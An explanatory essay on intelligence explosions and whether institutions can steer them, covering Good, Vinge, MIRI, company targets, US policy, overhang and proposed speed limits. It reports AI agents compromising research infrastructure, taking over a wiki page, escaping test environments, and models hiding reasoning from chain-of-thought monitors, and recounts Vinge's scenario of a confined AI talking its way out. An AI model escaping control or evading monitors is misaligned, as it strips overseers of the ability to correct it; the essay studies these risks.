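# Can institutions steer an intelligence explosion?

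## What an intelligence explosion is and what steering it would mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that would occur if AI systems took over the work of building better AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for an acceleration that fits years of advances into months or less. Nobody has observed one. For decades the idea interested few people outside science fiction, internet forums and a handful of research groups. But frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable systems of their time, now aim to automate their own research.

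Steering an intelligence explosion would mean deliberately changing its speed, direction, order or control. Organisations such as companies, ministries and campaign groups would have to do this, mostly through institutions, which are the lasting rules and practices (laws, treaties, markets, professional norms) that shape how organisations behave.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the intelligence explosion its name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Most writers now call such a machine a superintelligence. Good observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could.

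The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the next step, which Good left implicit, in *The Singularity* (2010). People build the first such machine, so it is at most as good as the best machine people can design. It can design a better machine than people can, and therefore one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would have nothing left to invent after the first ultraintelligent machine. His one condition was that the machine be "docile enough" to explain how people could control it.

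Good's argument is about what machines could do. Chalmers made this explicit by adding the condition "absent defeaters" to each claim that AI will reach human level, then pass it, then go far beyond it. A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers named disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a society that stopped the research because it thought an explosion undesirable would not refute Good's argument. The argument also gives no size or duration for each step. Machines could keep designing better machines even if each improvement took longer to find than the last.

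Good had already written of an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the world's problems, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings. The mathematician Alan Turing had anticipated part of this idea in a 1951 text, quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and at some stage to take control. Good's predicted dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. These errors are a reason to distrust forecasts of timing, but they are only weak evidence about whether the mechanism works.

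### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity", which people often use to mean an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". While Good's claim was about a cause, machines that design machines, Vinge's was that people can no longer predict or control events once minds greater than ours drive them.

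An intelligence explosion and a singularity could each happen without the other. Vinge listed four routes to the singularity, and only one involves an intelligent computer of the kind Good had in mind. In the others, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Conversely, an intelligence explosion that levelled off early could bring several years of hectic progress and still leave people able to understand their situation.

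Vinge also thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not expect confinement to work either. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to the prisoner's release.

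Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that "singularity" now commonly refers to the outcome of any rapid AI take-off. Vinge's narrower sense matters more for steering, because it implies that people must make any decisions about such a transition before it happens.

### The feedback loop in today's terms

Good imagined one very expensive machine, an artificial neural network. The current version of the argument involves a workforce of AI systems instead. A human researcher takes decades to train and can't be duplicated, but a trained AI system is a set of files, so a company can run as many copies as its compute (computing hardware and processing capacity) will support. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level systems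 need about as much compute to run as current ones.

Suppose a company has an AI system that can do the work of a good AI researcher. The company has many copies of it write code, propose experiments, run them and read the results. Some of their discoveries reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make the copies faster, or able to solve problems the previous generation couldn't. This larger, faster and more capable workforce then starts work on the next system.

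Feedback loops are common in technology. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example, and no explosion has followed. Chan and colleagues think automated AI research may differ because AI could do much more of the work itself. As AI systems replace people in more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the process, and the pace of human labour holds back less of it. Other limits remain, because experiments need compute, training a large system takes months, and discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends largely on the returns to research effort, i.e. how much more progress additional research produces.

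Two distinctions matter a good deal for what follows.

The first concerns what the AI workforce improves. In a software-driven explosion, progress comes from better algorithms, data and code on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and a company can use each improvement almost immediately. In a hardware-driven acceleration, AI systems help design and produce more and better chips, which usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect explosions that also involve hardware to begin more gradually, though they could still become very fast. Chip factories are large, slow to build and hard to hide, which would make steering easier. A software-driven explosion could get well under way inside one company before outsiders noticed, but it would still run on that company's chips, so control over compute would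 give some leverage in either case.

The other distinction is between a program that rewrites itself and a research process that improves. Popular accounts of recursive self-improvement tend to describe the program. Good also described a version of this, in which a selfish machine that refused to design its own replacement could improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly. The term covers an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, and it applies whether people still do nearly all of the work or none of it.

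Today, AI systems do part of the work in a company's research process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, when a system designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says this is not inevitable. A company's process offers many more places to intervene than a lone program would, because managers approve budgets, engineers review changes, and somebody decides to start a training run. But these opportunities disappear as people withdraw from the work. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults, and that a misaligned system, one that does not reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend, could corrupt the development of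 its successors.

### Four things to steer

The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, wrote that it wanted to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good, and that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. "Steering" here covers at least four separate choices, and a person may think one is still open and another already fixed.

**How fast progress goes.** Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without ending development. Ord mentions speed limits on the increase in capability per month. The argument for a limit is that safety work, deliberation inside the company, and the ability of the public and governments to understand what is going on speed up less than AI research does, or may not speed up at all. The argument against it is that a slower explosion also delays medical cures.

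Two equally fast intelligence explosions could differ greatly in danger, depending on which abilities AI systems gain first. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. It would therefore be worse if systems with advanced biological skills arrived before adequate safeguards against misuse. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke to Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) about steering the technology toward beneficial uses in fields where progress is very hard, such as cancer research.

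Steering an intelligence explosion includes choosing who controls the results. In 1962, Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. Davidson and colleagues expect a software-driven explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and one that spans the whole chain of AI and chip production to spread power over many countries and industries. The choice of who has control can conflict with the choice of speed, because if only the most cautious developer slows down, control may pass to a less cautious one.

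**Whether AI development crosses a given threshold at all.** The threshold might be superintelligence, or research done without people. Ord lists enforced pauses at set capability levels and bans on particular approaches to self-improvement. Vinge thought people don't really have this choice. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He still had some hope that people could influence the direction of the singularity, which he compared to an avalanche that small things set off. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and people can choose the initial conditions, although they may not know which nudge is the right one.

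### Who could steer, and with what

Frontier AI companies are closest to the process and control its two main inputs, compute and staff. A company can reserve some of its compute for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue intended aims, which leaves less for making them more capable. It can also decide which jobs stay with people, for instance by having a human engineer decide whether to start each large training run. Staff also have some power, because they can refuse the work or leave.

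Funders, whether investors, foundations or public agencies, can steer with money, which works best for influencing direction. Chan and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if somebody develops it) where ordinary incentives are too weak, such as for neglected disease treatments.

States can use most of the levers, but law is the one that sets them apart from other institutions. A legislature can require companies to report how far they have automated their research. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, but Chan and colleagues judge that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of their own AI systems for AI research or do not specify what companies must report. States can also influence how compute is used, for example by arranging for data-centre operators to pause particular research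 workloads in an emergency.

International bodies have few inputs of their own. They can give states a place to negotiate agreements and organise verification, which means checking that each party keeps its word. They can also foster norms, such as expecting countries to tell each other about serious AI incidents. Scientific communities also rely mainly on norms. A journal or conference may refuse to publish a method that its reviewers think is dangerous, which damages the author's reputation even where no law applies.

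Campaign groups rely on publicity, through petitions, protests and open letters, to influence those who hold the other levers. AI companies can use publicity too. In June 2026 Anthropic used its own account of automated research to raise the idea of slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industry-wide pause. Scientific American quoted a more guarded sentence, in which Anthropic favours having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier systems. Such an option would require most of the other levers.

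### The main positions

Some people want to bring about an intelligence explosion. Good, for example, opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Others, including Chan and colleagues, would let automated AI research continue under supervision and have governments prepare in advance to slow it if necessary. A third group would ban superintelligence, or postpone it until people know how to control it. Vinge argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, competition makes it unstoppable, so people can influence only its starting conditions. Still others deny that there is an explosion to steer, because they expect AI to be what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues summarise this view, AI's effects would be profound, but no larger than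 those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt.

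## The case for bringing an intelligence explosion about

Good wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine early because he thought human survival depended on it. Most later arguments for speed start instead from the premise that people already suffer and die from problems that far more capable AI might solve.

### The cost of delay

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 165,000 a day, most of them from disease. If an intelligence explosion let AI systems do decades of medical research in a few years, then starting it a year earlier would bring the cures a year earlier and save people who would otherwise have died during that year. Anyone who proposes a year's pause should therefore count those deaths among its harms.

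Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, argued this way as a teenager. In *Staring into the Singularity*, which he began in 1996, he wrote that he had had enough of a planet where 150,000 people die every day. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Amodei has since called for a slower pace, but people who favour speed have these benefits in mind. They also expect greater wealth. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that automated research can make advanced intelligence cheaper, so that people worldwide can benefit from it.

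The strength of the argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some 8.2 billion people are alive today. If a year's delay leads to 60 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, it saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). This threshold is the most favourable to haste, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. If it prevented only a quarter of them, the threshold would fall to about 0.2 points. So a person should accept the delay if they think the danger is substantial and a year of safety work would noticeably reduce it, but not if they think the danger is tiny or the extra year would change nothing.

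This calculation leaves out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included them and concluded that reducing the risk of human extinction matters more than speed. Every year's delay in settling space would forgo an enormous number of possible lives, but the future could last so long that, on a utilitarian count, cutting that risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Delay therefore matters most to those who give priority to people alive now, and especially to the old and the ill, who have the least time to wait.

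Discovering a drug earlier would bring the treatment earlier even if trials still took years, so a fixed delay between the two doesn't weaken the argument. The objection that trials are slow works only if something other than discovery limits how soon treatments arrive, such as the number of trials that hospitals can run. A better objection is that many of the cures may not need an intelligence explosion. If existing AI systems, or specialised ones, could find most of them, then pausing automated AI research would lead to far fewer deaths than the simple calculation suggests.

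### The singularitarians and their institute

The word "singularitarian" dates from 1991, when Mark Plus used it for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Plus was a member of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The word later came to mean an activist, a "friend of the Singularity". Yudkowsky set out the activist's creed in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), which describes the singularity as a possible, beneficial and non-mystical event that its supporters should work to bring about.

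The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea much better known with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he dated the singularity to around 2045. He defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, a less demanding definition than Yudkowsky's. Kurzweil based his forecast on the long exponential improvement of computing, which leaves activists little to do. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan dismissed the vision as religious rather than scientific. He may well be right about some believers' motives, but those motives don't determine whether AI systems could speed up AI research.

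Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to accelerate the development of AI. Within eight months he had started to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence. This undermined the case for speed, since a superintelligence that doesn't care about people has no particular reason to cure their diseases. Yudkowsky turned from how to build powerful AI to how to build "friendly" AI. In 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley and concentrated on identifying and managing the risks, which AI scientists largely ignored at the time.

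The institute sold its name in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following month. Its researchers kept looking for ways to design AI systems that would stay friendly as they changed. By about 2023 they had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was now prioritizing policy and public communication, and that it wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people until researchers understand such systems much better. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

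MIRI could not undo its influence on others by changing its own aims. From 2006 it organised the Singularity Summit, a conference with early funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of their first backers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI, citing DeepMind's funding and the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the episode suggests that a small organisation can help to hasten a technology and then find it much harder to slow it down.

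### The careful developer

Other organisations pursued speed for a more defensive reason, arguing that if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, the most careful developer should build it first. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public through a lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI opened that December. In 2021, former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, which describes its work as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

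On this view, an early lead is valuable because a careful developer could use the time to test its systems or put them to work on safety. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and that capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. If that is correct, some of the work needed to make an intelligence explosion safe can only happen once one has nearly begun.

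The argument holds only if the technology is coming regardless, the leader's margin is large enough to use, and the leader can tell whether its own systems are aligned. OpenAI admits serious doubt about the last condition, writing that it does not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and that it cannot assume safety work will keep up with capabilities.

The developer must also stay careful under pressure, and OpenAI's record on this from the summer of 2026 is mixed. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This was costly and voluntary. But Fortune (2026) reported in September that a different group of OpenAI's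 agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had failed to disclose it.

Another difficulty is that several developers can believe the argument at once, and each founder who sets out to be the careful one adds another competitor. OpenAI tried to address this in its 2018 charter by promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building human-level AI before it did. The promise follows from the argument, which is a reason for a careful developer to be first, whichever company that is. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless remained rivals.

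### Targets for automated AI research

OpenAI has set target dates for automating AI research, the step that would start the feedback loop. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman said the company was on course to have an AI assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). OpenAI now gives March 2028 as the date for the fully automated researcher.

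On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first one. The company counts a system as a research intern if it can carry out clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI processing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

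OpenAI met its 2026 target on time by its own definition and measurements, but the definition is fairly modest. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, the 3.1 figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. An agent-workday may also produce much less than a human one. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which is much less than "a few days". Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

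OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward its 2028 target, but the target may have become less ambitious. Bellan's report described a "fully automated" researcher, while OpenAI now describes one that works under human supervision. A supervised system could speed up research a great deal and still leave people able to stop it.

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would presumably be a very good AI researcher, though Anthropic did not promise to automate its research by then. The forecast period has not yet ended.

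A company can work toward automated research without wanting an intelligence explosion. OpenAI is building useful research systems, the main ingredient of such an explosion, but writes that its reasons for doing so "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It says that whether to pursue rapid RSI should depend on human control and on informed democratic decisions.

### National advantage and US policy

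The US government argues for speed mainly because of China. On a visit to Ireland in September 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he also suggested winning would itself help to address the risks. This is the careful-developer argument applied to a country. A state that leads in AI gains military and economic power and can shape how others use the technology. If it holds back and its rival doesn't, it gives up that position and faces the same dangers anyway.

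Trump's administration had already acted on this view. In June the president signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies and to protect the systems from foreign theft and manipulation, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). On September 26, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to other things he considers hoaxes, including climate change. He also rejected working with China on the technology, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

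On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A week earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had just ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence" (Riley, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, 2026). A policy of leading in super intelligence therefore means leading in AI generally, and doesn't commit the government to an intelligence explosion.

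Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the group must plan for AI-enabled threats to society while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". It will recommend ways for agencies to respond better with the powers they already have. Clayton thinks "the risk of not being first is high", and he rejected the coordinated slowdown that some company heads had proposed.

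In November Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. But he opposed any rules that would let China get far ahead, and claimed that China itself has nothing comparable (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*). China has in fact required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, though these rules mainly control content and do not limit how fast capabilities grow.

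Ten days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need careful management. He then told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). At the same meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's two sets of remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means light rules that don't reduce the United States' lead, but nobody outside the administration can yet say which rules those would be.

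Trump's argument is in some tension with his claim that the United States leads China "by a lot". The larger the lead, the more time the country could spend on safety without losing it. Putting speed above everything else makes the most sense when the race is close, or when even a short delay would decide it. The argument that winning reduces the risks also holds only if the winner controls what it has built. If a rapid intelligence explosion produced a misaligned superintelligence, it would hardly matter which country's company had trained it.

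The administration seems to believe that governments can influence the pace of AI, at least abroad. Days before the Shenzhen speech, Business Standard reported, the Commerce Department issued a licensing rule for advanced chips that covers data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop China and other adversaries from using American-designed processors offshore. The administration is trying to slow a competitor by limiting its compute, and limits on compute are also central to the dispute about pauses.

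### The overhang argument

Some people who take the dangers seriously still oppose a pause, because they fear it would create an overhang, a stock of unused potential that builds up while development is held back, and so make later progress more abrupt. Suppose a company doubles its compute every year, and a pause stops it from training larger models for three years. When the pause ends, it has eight times as much compute as at the start and can make the whole increase in a single step. Without the pause, it would have trained a somewhat larger model each year and had time to find the faults in each one.

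The pause in this example still delays the more capable model, but society may have less warning before it arrives. The problem is worse for an intelligence explosion, because compute also determines how many automated researchers a company can run. If AI systems learn to do research only after years of data centre construction, the automated workforce will start out larger than if they had learned while chips were scarce, and the feedback loop may run much faster from the outset.

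Altman argued for starting early in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He thought a gradual take-off would be safer than a sudden one, and that an earlier start made a gradual one more likely because the compute overhang would be smaller. This argument supports hurrying with software but holding back on hardware. Companies have advanced both at full speed, and OpenAI reports that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025.

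The usual reply is that a pause can also limit compute. Governments could restrict the production and sale of advanced chips or the construction of large data centres, which would make the overhang much smaller. They could also lift the pause in stages, for instance by allowing only a fixed increase in training compute each year. The company in the example above would then own eight times as much compute but could not use it all in its next training run.

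The overhang argument requires companies to keep buying chips during a pause at nearly the rate they would have otherwise. That is plausible if the chips can earn money by running existing models, but less so if investors were paying mainly for the next generation. The argument also requires that the pause end suddenly and that the extra time do little for safety. Those who reply that compute can be limited must assume that governments can find and control most of the world's advanced chips, and can keep this up for years in every country that matters. Even then, an overhang would form without new data centres if researchers kept finding more efficient methods during the pause, because the same chips would support a more capable system.

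OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is a small example of how restricting work on one class of models can shift computing power to others. On August 7, the company confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI examined fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. This was one week at one company, and it involved chips OpenAI already had, so it can't show whether firms would keep buying hardware through a long pause. But it suggests that much other AI research would continue during a pause limited to the most capable models.

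## The case for slowing and supervising an intelligence explosion

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion would let companies go on automating AI research, but under limits that governments could tighten if the danger grew. Chan and colleagues made a detailed case for this in September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Senior people at competing AI companies rarely sign the same policy proposals. But their signatures don't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything, and both companies would benefit from a policy that lets the research continue.

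Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they don't claim that an explosion is certain. Their argument is largely about timing, because passing a law, training inspectors or building a secure data centre can take years, while an explosion could take months. A government that waited for proof would probably have no usable tools when it arrived. If a government prepares and no explosion comes, it will have spent money on inspectors and plans that it needed less than it expected.

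### Three dangers

An intelligence explosion would give society less time to respond to each new AI ability, or to decide against developing it. This could cause trouble even where AI helps defenders as much as attackers, as in computer security. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, one of its models found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Repairing flaws then replaced finding them as the slowest step. An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, while a hospital has to test each repair and install it without interrupting care. Chan and colleagues expect the gap between attack and defense to be wider for biological viruses and vaccines.

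People could also lose control of AI systems because they would no longer do the work that lets them find and correct faults. There are early signs of this at AI companies. Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Fortune reported that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents handle much of that work. This saves time, but the teams probably learn less about what is going wrong.

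Companies could have AI systems watch other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's main method, chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI trains the model on its results and tries not to reward or punish the written steps, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to conceal a bad plan in them. Pachocki says the company can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. During the summer of 2026, AI agents from more than one developer escaped their test environments and acted on outside computer systems without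 permission.

The remaining danger is that power could become too concentrated. Companies, states and branches of government can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack it first. Within a country, a leader who wants to seize power needs officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

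A remedy for one of these dangers can make another worse. Putting all advanced AI research into a single, closely guarded project, for example, might make the research easier to oversee but would give whoever ran the project enormous power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the effects could be milder than they fear. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, physical experiments and supply chains might still take time, and AI could speed up safety research too. They still think the chance of severe harm is large enough to justify preparing.

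### Finding out what companies are doing

Because companies use new systems internally first, Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports on how far each company has automated its research. These would include the share of research contributions that AI systems make and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Companies would also report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists need those figures to estimate the returns to research effort.

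A figure that Anthropic published voluntarily shows how a reporting duty might work. The company says that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Suppose a law made every frontier AI company report this figure monthly and set a capability threshold at 50 percent. A company that crossed the threshold would have to admit independent auditors to check on site how it decides which AI systems may change its training code. If the auditors found that nobody was reviewing those changes, the regulator could intervene before the next training run. Under a law that applied only to finished products, the regulator might learn of the problem months later or never.

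Chan and colleagues point to precedents in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks. An AI regulator would need staff with comparable expertise. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed that Congress give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Under the proposal, the center would advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. That is little money compared with what companies spend on AI, but without such expertise a government could receive every report on time and still fail to notice that AI progress was accelerating.

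### A speed limit on capabilities

Knowing about an acceleration is useful only if someone can respond. The most direct tool Chan and colleagues suggest is a "speed limit", a cap on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. They don't propose a number or a procedure, but a limit could work roughly as follows.

A regulator combines unpublished tests of AI research, hacking and biology into a single score. The best systems have been gaining ten points a year, and the regulator allows each company a gain of fifteen. In February a company tests a new system before letting it do any research, and finds that it scores twelve points higher than the one the company used in December. The company may put it to work, but has only three points left for the year. In April its automated researchers produce a successor that scores another ten points higher. The company must keep this successor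 out of its research until the next year's allowance begins, or until it convinces the regulator that its safeguards are good enough. Until then the successor can't help build the next system, so the feedback loop pauses.

The limit has to cover internal deployment. If it applied only when a company released a product, the successor could work on its own replacement in private for as long as the company liked.

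Measurement would be a serious difficulty. Chan and colleagues admit that researchers have no settled way to combine gains in efficiency and ability into one measure of software quality. A single score could also hide a dangerous jump in one field, so the regulator would probably need separate caps for skills such as designing viruses. Companies might save up improvements and apply them all when the new allowance began each January, which would create a small overhang. Shorter allowance periods would reduce this problem but require more testing.

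Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except a favoured one. Applying the same tests to all companies would make favouritism easier to detect but would not rule it out. The cap would also delay some benefits, so Chan and colleagues want policymakers to weigh the lost progress against the danger.

Other measures could accompany a cap or replace it. Governments could require companies to run certain automated research systems on networks with no outside connection, so that the systems could not copy themselves out or act on the internet. Governments could also agree to share reports of serious incidents and state in advance which actions by a rival they would try to deter. Otherwise, a state that mistook an ordinary expansion of a rival's research for a bid for dominance might respond with force.

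### Preparing for the effects

Even if a speed limit worked, people would still have to adapt to a great deal of change. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control, as well as better medical defences against AI-designed diseases. They also suggest ways to preserve checks on power, such as requiring AI systems to follow the law.

This last measure is meant to replace a protection that automation could remove. If a government had replaced most of an agency's staff with AI systems, a minister could instruct them to compile secret files on opposition politicians. Human officials might have refused or told a journalist. If the procurement contract required systems that obey the law, and independent testers had confirmed that they do, the systems would refuse and record the instruction for a court or parliamentary committee. The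 minister would then have to find people willing to do the work, as would have been necessary before automation.

The safeguard works only if the systems are aligned and the minister can't secretly have them retrained, so someone outside the agency has to control changes to them. This requirement is much easier to write into the first contracts than to demand from a government that already depends on AI systems and has found their obedience convenient.

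### What company leaders have said about slowing down

Anthropic says it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would achieve much less, because another company would take the lead and nothing would make the others stop and deliberate.

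These conditions are sensible, but they mean the commitment requires little for now, because the verification system it depends on doesn't exist. A training run is also far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic has said it will do research and work with others to build what a credible slowdown would require, so its progress on that work is a better test of its intentions than its statement about pausing.

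Pachocki attaches fewer conditions, writing that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety bars, meaning conditions a developer must meet before it continues. He then wants these bars to be widely mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

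Pachocki argues for continuing development partly because AI is needed to defend against dangerous AI, and partly because much of the progress on alignment so far has come out of general AI research. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only once companies had built models that reason in writing. If this pattern continues, a complete halt would also hold back some of the safety work it was meant to allow. He therefore favors directing automated research toward alignment and monitoring, and slowing development when confidence in them falls behind.

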